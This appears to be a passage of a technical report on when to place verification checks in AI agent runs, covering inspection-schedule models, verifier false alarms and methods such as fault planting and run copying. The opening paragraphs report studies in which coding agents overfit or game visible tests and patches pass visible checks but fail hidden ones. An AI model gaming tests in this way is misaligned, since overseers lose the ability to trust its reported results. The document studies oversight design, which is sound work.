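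A pass becomes less trustworthy when an agent repeatedly tries to satisfy a check it can see. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), 229 software patches passed the tests visible to the model, and 50 of them (22 percent) failed the hidden tests. The model then revised patches that had failed the visible tests, and 22 more passed. Of these, 14 (64 percent) failed the hidden tests. Some of that difference must come from difficulty, since the revised patches were for problems the model had failed to solve at first. The revisions added 8 correct patches and 14 wrong ones, so accepting them was worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong patch is less than about 57 percent of the benefit from a correct one.

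The agent may also write the check itself. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) examined patches that passed a test the agent had written to reproduce the fault. Of these patches, 17 to 26 percent from SWE-agent, which chooses its own steps, failed the real tests, compared with 4 to 5 percent from Agentless, which follows a fixed procedure. Both systems used models from 2024, and they differ in more than their tests.

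In *EvilGenie* (2025), models gamed the tests far more often on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, though only nine problems were ambiguous. Anthropic's more capable reasoning models gamed the tests less, but the results don't rule out that gaming had moved to harder tasks as models improved.

Hiding the details of a check can make the agent's work slightly worse. When the model in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* saw only whether its patch had passed, fewer of its patches passed the visible tests, but slightly fewer passed the hidden tests too. In *SpecBench*, adding visible tests of combined features reduced the gap between visible and hidden test results from 35 points to 9 on the database task but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task. The operator can instead show the agent detailed results from intermediate checks and keep a separate final check that it never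 sees. The final check then measures work that the agent hasn't adapted to it, as long as the agent doesn't receive the details when it fails.

### When feedback helps

Feedback can still help agents. Gupta and Chandwani's agents repaired most errors that produced a clear message, and in Ji and colleagues' paired test, guidance that described the failure raised the final score three times as often as it lowered it. In both cases, the agents received an objection they could act on or test.

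*FeedbackEval* (2025) measured how often language models repaired faulty code after a single round of feedback. They succeeded 63.6 percent of the time when given several kinds of feedback together, 57.9 percent with test results and 49.2 percent with compiler messages. In one example, a test result identified an argument that didn't belong, and the model removed it. Given only a vague instruction to fix the code, the model made a superficial change and left the fault in place. The models are old by now, and because all the code started out faulty, the experiment can't detect whether feedback leads a model to break working code.

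Exact checks can avoid disruption almost entirely. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested programs that examine an agent's command before it runs. On 9,930 commands for 482 tools, the full check caught 95.8 percent of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0 percent of the valid ones, the same false-alarm rate as in the worked example. All the false alarms came from the part that compared a command's options with the tool's help text, and they occurred where the documentation was incomplete. The parts that checked the syntax and whether the program existed caught half of the errors and raised no false alarms.

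When a check raises no false alarms, d is zero, and so is the threshold d / (r + d). Such a check can run before every command, and it helps even an agent that rarely fails, as long as it sometimes rescues that agent. The gain depends on how many of the agent's errors the check can catch. If a third of the errors in the twenty-step run were invalid commands and the exact checks stopped half of them, the fresh-error rate would fall from 5 to about 4.2 percent, and the cost with a check every five steps would fall from 36.2 to 34.6. The exact checks would still miss valid commands that do the wrong thing.

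## How can checks be planned without these assumptions?

The serial model is still a good guide where an operator can build the agent system to fit it. Elsewhere, the plan has to account for self-repair, latent errors, shared blind spots and how the agent reacts to the result of each check.

### Where the serial model still works

Suppose a program handles invoices with four language-model calls, which in turn read the amounts, convert the currencies, assign each amount to a budget and write a summary. Each call starts with a fresh context containing only the output it needs, so an error can reach later work only through that output. No later call reopens earlier work, so the plan has little self-repair to allow for. Ordinary code checks whatever it can exactly, such as whether the amounts add up to the invoice total. Such a check detects an error at once, shares no training with the model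 and rarely rejects correct work. If an output fails, the system discards it and makes the call again, so the agent never reads an objection.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derived the same spacing formula that the twenty-step run uses and tested it on GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model from OpenAI. Each task was a chain of 16 arithmetic steps, each of which multiplied a number by one constant, added another and kept the last 16 digits. They estimated the error rate at 4.9 percent a step on separate data and fixed their forecasts before the test. For checks that took as much work as 1, 4 and 16 steps, the formula gave spacings of 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, and those spacings also required the least work in the experiment. In a further test on 100 new chains, the rule they had fixed in advance gave a check every four steps with rollback. The work per chain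 was equivalent to 25.2 model calls, as forecast, and one chain failed.

The experiment met most of the assumptions by design. The check was a program that computed the right answer independently, so it could detect every error immediately. The error rate varied sharply from one point in the chains to another, but the average costs were still close to the forecasts.

One of their proofs helps explain this. Suppose the chance of an error at the next step always lies between a low rate and a high rate, whatever has happened so far. The expected cost then lies between the formula's values at those two rates, even if errors depend on one another within or between attempts. In the twenty-step run with a check every five steps, rates between 3 and 8 percent give an expected cost between 32.6 and 42.5. The proof still requires a perfect check and a full rollback.

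The formula also assumes that a check takes the same time however much work it covers. That is reasonable for many programs, but a language model that rereads every step takes longer to check a longer segment. If checking time is proportional to segment length, Zhao, Guo and colleagues show that it is best to check after every step. Waiting longer saves no checking time and only adds rework.

They also compared fresh contexts with full histories, on 70 chains of 16 linked maths problems. GPT-6 Astra solved all 70 when each call received only the answers it depended on and another call checked the result. It solved 67 when every call received the whole history and nothing checked the result. Chance could explain a difference of three chains, but the fresh contexts used about an eleventh as many input tokens.

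### Four states instead of two

An item on a production line is either good or defective, but an agent's run needs at least four states. It is clean if no error affects the work. It has a latent error if something is wrong but nothing shows it yet, and a visible error once a check could find evidence of it. It is beyond repair when the agent can no longer reach the right result, even with feedback, although a rollback might still work.

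Each step moves the run between these states. The probabilities below are illustrative, but they match the earlier figures: a fresh-error rate of 5 percent, errors that stay hidden for about three steps, and an agent that eventually repairs 55 percent of them.

| From | To clean | To latent | To visible | To beyond repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Latent error | 0 | 70% | 30% | 0 |
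| Visible error | 22% | 0 | 60% | 18% |
| Beyond repair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The operator can't see which state the run is in, so they hold a belief, which is a probability for each state. They use the table to update this belief after every step. For example, the new probability that the run is clean is 0.95 times the old probability that it is clean plus 0.22 times the old probability of a visible error.

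A verdict updates the belief by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each state's probability by the chance of that verdict in that state, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the verifier rejects 70 percent of runs that have visible errors or are beyond repair, and 10 percent of the others. It rejects runs with latent errors no more often than sound ones because latent errors show no sign it can detect.

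| After five steps | Clean | Latent error | Visible error | Beyond repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 79.5% | 12.2% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| After a pass | 84.2% | 12.9% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| After a rejection | 53.0% | 8.1% | 30.4% | 8.4% |

After the pass, a latent error is slightly more likely than before, because the pass rules out other possibilities but not that one. After the rejection, the run is still more likely to be clean than not, so an operator who always rolled back would usually discard sound work.

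Choosing when to check is now what operations researchers call a partially observable Markov decision process. The true state is hidden, the next state depends only on the current one and on what the operator does, and each observation is an imperfect clue. Let J(t, b) be the lowest expected cost from step t onwards when the operator's belief is b. Then

J(t, b) = the smaller of

(no check) 1 + J(t+1, b × P)

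(check) c + Pr(pass) × [1 + J(t+1, b_pass × P)] + Pr(reject) × K(t, b_reject)

J(T, b) = R × [1 − b(clean)]

Here P is the table of moves, c is the cost of a check, and R is the loss from a failed run of T steps. The updated beliefs are b_pass and b_reject. K is the lowest expected cost among the responses to a rejection, such as ignoring it, showing it to the agent, rolling back or calling a person. The value of a check is the cost without it minus the cost with it. If the operator would do the same thing after a pass or a rejection, the check can't affect the outcome, so its value is −c.

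The serial model is a special case in which errors become visible at once, nobody repairs them without a check, and the verifier is never wrong. Every check followed by rollback then leaves a run that is certainly clean. Because the belief about the run is the same after each check, the planner only has to track where the last check was. White could therefore treat the problem as a shortest-route problem. With imperfect checks, the planner has to carry the belief forward, and after a rollback it also needs a belief about the saved state.

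A computer can solve the problem easily, because rounding every probability to the nearest 2 percent leaves only 23,426 possible beliefs at each step. Finding the right inputs is much harder.

| Quantity | Data that would give it |
|---|---|
| Fresh-error rate at each step | Runs with a labelled first mistake, counting only those still clean |
| Rate at which latent errors become visible | The root cause and first symptom of each error |
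| Rates of self-repair and of getting beyond repair | Runs that continue without any check |
| Chance that the verifier rejects, in each state | Verdicts on work whose true state people have established |
| Effect of an objection on sound and on faulty work | The same run continued with and without the objection |

Four states may also be too few. If latent errors surfaced at a constant 30 percent a step, fewer than 1 in 200 would still be hidden after 15 steps. In the failed runs that Hu and colleagues studied, 54 percent were still hidden by then. A planner could fit this better with two kinds of latent error, one that surfaces quickly and one that surfaces slowly. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43 percent of failed runs, because the failure built up gradually. In such runs, the boundary between clean and latent depends on the labeller's judgement.

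### What one check is worth

The twenty-step run shows how much the assumptions matter. Consider a single check after step 5, and suppose a failed run loses the equivalent of 100 steps of work and, to isolate this check, the agent makes no new errors after step 5.

The chance of an error in the first five steps is 22.6 percent. In the serial model, the check finds every such error and a rollback removes it. This avoids an expected loss of 22.6 and adds 1.1 for redone steps, so the check saves about 21.5, not counting the cost of the check itself.

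For an agent, each error has to pass through several more stages before the check can help. The factors below come from the earlier sections on self-repair, visibility, verifiers and feedback.

| What has to happen | Factor | Loss the check can still avoid |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes an error in the first five steps | 0.226 | 22.6 |
| The agent doesn't repair it without help | 0.45 | 10.2 |
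| The error is visible when the check runs | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| The verifier catches it | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| The agent uses the feedback to fix it | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The check therefore avoids a loss of 1.4, less than a tenth of the serial model's figure. But if the verifier rejects 10 percent of sound work and the agent then ruins that work half the time, the check also causes an expected loss of 0.774 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 100, or 3.9. This counts only runs that never had an error. If the agent has also finished its own repairs by the time of the check, more work is sound and the loss rises to about 4.5. Either way, the operator would do better without this check. The false-alarm rate would have to be below 3.7 percent for the check to avoid more loss than it causes. Even with no false alarms, the check would not be worth running, because it costs 2 and avoids a loss of only 1.4.

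An executable test that catches 95 percent of the visible errors, and whose message the agent always uses, avoids a loss of 3.9. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it ruins work worth 0.4, so its net benefit is about 3.5, or 1.5 after subtracting the resources used to run the check. More than half of the improvement over the first verifier comes from the lower false-alarm rate.

How the operator responds to the verdict also matters. If the operator keeps the first verifier but, after a rejection, discards the five steps without showing the agent the objection, the check is worth about +1.2 instead of −2.5. This is because a false alarm then mostly just wastes five steps. That value is still too small to justify running the check.

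If unchecked later steps could also go wrong, every gain and loss in the outcome would shrink, because a run rescued at step 5 might still fail later.

Multiplying the factors is right only if they are independent, and several probably aren't. An agent tends to repair the errors it can see. Suppose it repairs 80 percent of the visible errors and 38 percent of the hidden ones, which is still about 55 percent overall. Then only 8 percent of errors are both visible and unrepaired, instead of 18 percent, and the check avoids a loss of 0.6 instead of 1.4. A verifier built from the same model makes this worse, since it will mostly catch what the worker would have noticed.

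Other links work in the opposite direction. People usually measure a verifier's miss rate on finished work that still contains hidden errors, so the factor of 0.7 may already include part of the factor of 0.4. Clear evidence, such as a failed test, also makes an error easier to catch and fix. The chain rule still gives the right answer if each factor covers only the errors that got through the stages above it, which requires following the same errors through every stage.

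The four-state model tracks the order of events. With the table of moves above, it gives an avoided loss of about 1.0, because some of the visible errors have already made the run unrecoverable by step 5.

### Methods that need fewer assumptions

An operator can learn where checks matter without estimating every factor. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) does this by planting faults in workflows, in which a planning model splits a task into subtasks and passes results from one to the next. The system first runs a workflow normally, then plants a fault in one subtask by changing its instructions, removing some of its context or replacing its output. It reruns everything after the fault and measures how much the final accuracy falls.

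Over more than 100 workflows and 15,000 recorded runs, faults in the last subtask did the most harm, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle did the least harm, because later subtasks often corrected them. Among the middle subtasks, those that combined the most inputs were the most sensitive. Sherlock therefore checks the last subtask, then the first, then the middle ones in order of their number of inputs, until the budget runs out. With the same verifiers and budget, this placement gave higher accuracy than spacing the checks evenly or placing them at random.

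Sherlock measures self-repair and later damage together, so it needs no separate figure for either. But it assumes that planted faults resemble real ones, and that a subtask's position affects its sensitivity similarly in new workflows. It measures how much an error hurts but not how often one occurs, so a subtask that almost never fails can still rank near the top of the list. The subtasks ran on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a stronger model might correct more of the faults in the middle of a workflow.

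*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) decides where to check while the agent is working. A small model scores each action a coding agent proposes. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and the small model chooses one before anything runs. On 500 real software issues, this raised the success rate of MiniMax-M2.7 from 75.5 to 77.2 percent and added 9 percent to the cost, with alternatives compared at only 3.4 percent of steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose actions were not in the small model's training data, the rate rose from 72.6 to 74.3 percent at 13 percent more cost. These gains are not much larger than the variation between repeated runs, about one point. The method assumes that a low score marks a step where alternatives would help, and the team chose the score threshold using 202 of the same issues.

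A verifier's scores still have to become decisions. *E-valuator* does this with a test that the operator can apply after every step. It needs finished runs with known outcomes and the verifier's score at each step. From some of them, it estimates how much more likely the scores so far are in a failing run than in a successful one:

M(t) = P(scores up to step t | the run fails) / P(scores up to step t | the run succeeds)

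The operator records the highest value of M(t) in each successful run from a separate set, then sets the alarm threshold so that at most a chosen share α of successful runs would exceed it. Since each run contributes only its highest value, the scores within a run may depend on one another in any way. The method accounts for the small sample by allowing a probability δ that the threshold is too low. If α and δ are both 5 percent, the operator needs at least 59 successful runs.

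An alarm on a run that the agent would have rescued by itself counts as false, so the operator doesn't have to measure self-repair separately. The limit also covers the whole run, not each check. If α is 5 percent, the operator intervenes only at the first alarm, and half of the false alarms ruin the run, then at most 2.5 percent of successful runs are lost. In the twenty-step run, four ordinary checks, each with a 10 percent false alarm rate, ruined 19 percent of successful runs.

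*E-valuator* assumes that new runs resemble the ones that set the threshold. A new model or a new kind of task breaks this assumption. Intervening in a run does too, so the guarantee ends at the first alarm that the agent sees. The guarantee doesn't limit missed errors, and the method can't help if the verifier's scores look the same in good and bad runs. In the paper's best reported case, stopping flagged runs kept 90 percent of the agent's accuracy while using 80 percent of the tokens.

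Other designs avoid statistical judgements where they can. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, put simple programs between the agent and its next step. One program tests whether an answer occurs in any of the documents the agent retrieved. The agent can't overrule a rejection, and each check allows a fixed number of retries, which prevents the endless retries that correlated failures can cause. When the retries run out, the system declines to answer and reports which check failed.

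Their pilot used a model with 8 billion parameters and questions that need facts from four documents. In ten runs without checks, the agent never answered, and every run hit a limit on steps or tokens. In ten runs with checks and no separate planning stage, it answered eight times and declined twice. The programs made eight of the nine corrections without calling a model. The pilot had only 47 runs on five questions, and the version with checks also had new rules about repeated actions and long outputs, which may explain part of the gain. These checks also assume that someone can write down in advance what a wrong output looks like, but an answer that appears in a retrieved document may still answer a different question.

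Scout, the small verifier that Rahman and colleagues trained to locate mistakes, can be used without interfering with the agent. The agent attempts the task several times, and Scout picks the finished run it rates most likely to be correct. Gradual failures pose no special problem here, because nobody has to decide where they began.

| Benchmark | Attempts per task | One attempt | Scout's choice | Loss from a failure at which the extra attempts pay |
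|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 5 | 81.8% | 90.2% | 48 runs' worth |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 75.6% | 78.0% | 83 runs' worth |
| BixBench | 16 | 50.1% | 53.2% | 484 runs' worth |

The last column divides the cost of the extra attempts by the gain in success and excludes the cost of running Scout. By the same measure, SWE-Verifier's selective checks break even when a failure costs about as much as five runs with MiniMax-M2.7, or eight with DeepSeek. Choosing among finished runs therefore suits work where failures are very expensive or where the operator would run several attempts anyway.

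The Terminal-Bench result comes from 89 tasks, so the gain is seven or eight tasks. Scout was trained on terminal and software runs, not on BixBench's bioinformatics tasks, so its gain on BixBench is probably the best guide to how well it would work in a new field. The approach assumes that at least one attempt succeeds, that Scout can recognise it, and that the agent can repeat the task without side effects. The last assumption fails if, for example, an agent booking a flight buys a ticket on each attempt.

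### Copying a run to measure a check

The most direct way to measure the value of a check is to copy the run. The operator saves a run at a given step, including its files, running programs and conversation. One copy continues with the check and the other without it, and the operator compares the final results. The average difference over many runs is the value of a check at that step. The results already include the effects of self-repair, latent errors, the verifier's blind spots and the agent's reaction, so the operator doesn't have to estimate them.

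*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains coding agents by copying runs in a similar way. At up to four steps in a run, the system restores the saved state, has the agent take a different action, lets it finish and compares the two outcomes. The same method could compare continuing with a check to continuing without one.

A copy is useful only if it behaves as the original would have, so Li and colleagues ran candidate tasks three times and kept those that gave consistent results. Copying also took 133 of the 321 hours of processor time in their main experiment. In a smaller experiment, their training method lost its advantage when copying took somewhere between two and four times as much processor time.

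Two copies can also end differently by chance. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) reduces this by allowing randomness only at the copied decision, after which the model always produces its most likely output. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one document from an agent's search results and reuses the recorded steps before that point, so both versions have the same past. An operator whose agent normally runs with some randomness should still eventually test it that way, since an effect measured on the most likely continuation may not hold for the others.

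The number of copies needed depends on how often the check changes anything. If a check lowers the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, as the language-model verifier did above, and half of all pairs would end differently by chance, the operator would need roughly 6,500 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. But if passing the check doesn't affect the agent, the check can change the outcome only of runs the verifier rejects. The verifier above rejects about 11 percent of runs, so each rejection lowers the chance of success by about 23 points on average. An operator who first ran the verifier on saved states and copied only the rejected runs would need about 70 pairs. These would come from about 660 runs, most of which could stop after the fifth step.

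Ji and colleagues' paired test of guidance was an experiment of this kind. The same design could compare checks at different steps, or the same check followed by feedback in one copy and by rollback in the other. The result holds only for the other checks scheduled in the experiment, since a check at step 5 is less useful if another at step 8 would catch the same errors. The experiment also has to simulate external services so that the copies don't repeat real actions.

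### Have inspection schedules been tested on live agents?

Nobody appears to have published a test that used an inspection model to schedule checks for tool-using agents on open-ended tasks and compared that schedule with alternatives. The arithmetic chains of Zhao, Guo and colleagues come closest to testing the model itself, but they lack nearly everything that distinguishes an agent from a production line.

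Two other studies compared approaches similar to the serial model's advice with other plans on more realistic work. When steps are identical, the model recommends spacing checks roughly evenly. Ro and colleagues found that even spacing did worse than a plan based on planted faults, but their workflows had fixed subtasks, and they didn't calculate the spacing from measured error rates.

Zou and colleagues used MiniMax-M2.7 to try several schedules on the 500 software issues. Their check chose among five proposed actions instead of accepting or rejecting finished work, and each schedule with checks ran only once.

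| When the verifier compared actions | Share of steps | Tasks solved | Cost relative to no checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (average of three runs) | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every five steps | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Only while the agent was finishing the task | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

The success rates are too close to rank the schedules, but regular checks added 39 percent to the cost.

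Changing what the agent knew had a larger effect. In one version, the team told the agent that a verifier would choose among its actions and asked it to propose varied alternatives. The agent solved 69 to 70 percent of the tasks, five to six percentage points fewer than without any checks. The largest change came early, when the agent would normally move from exploring the code to fixing it.
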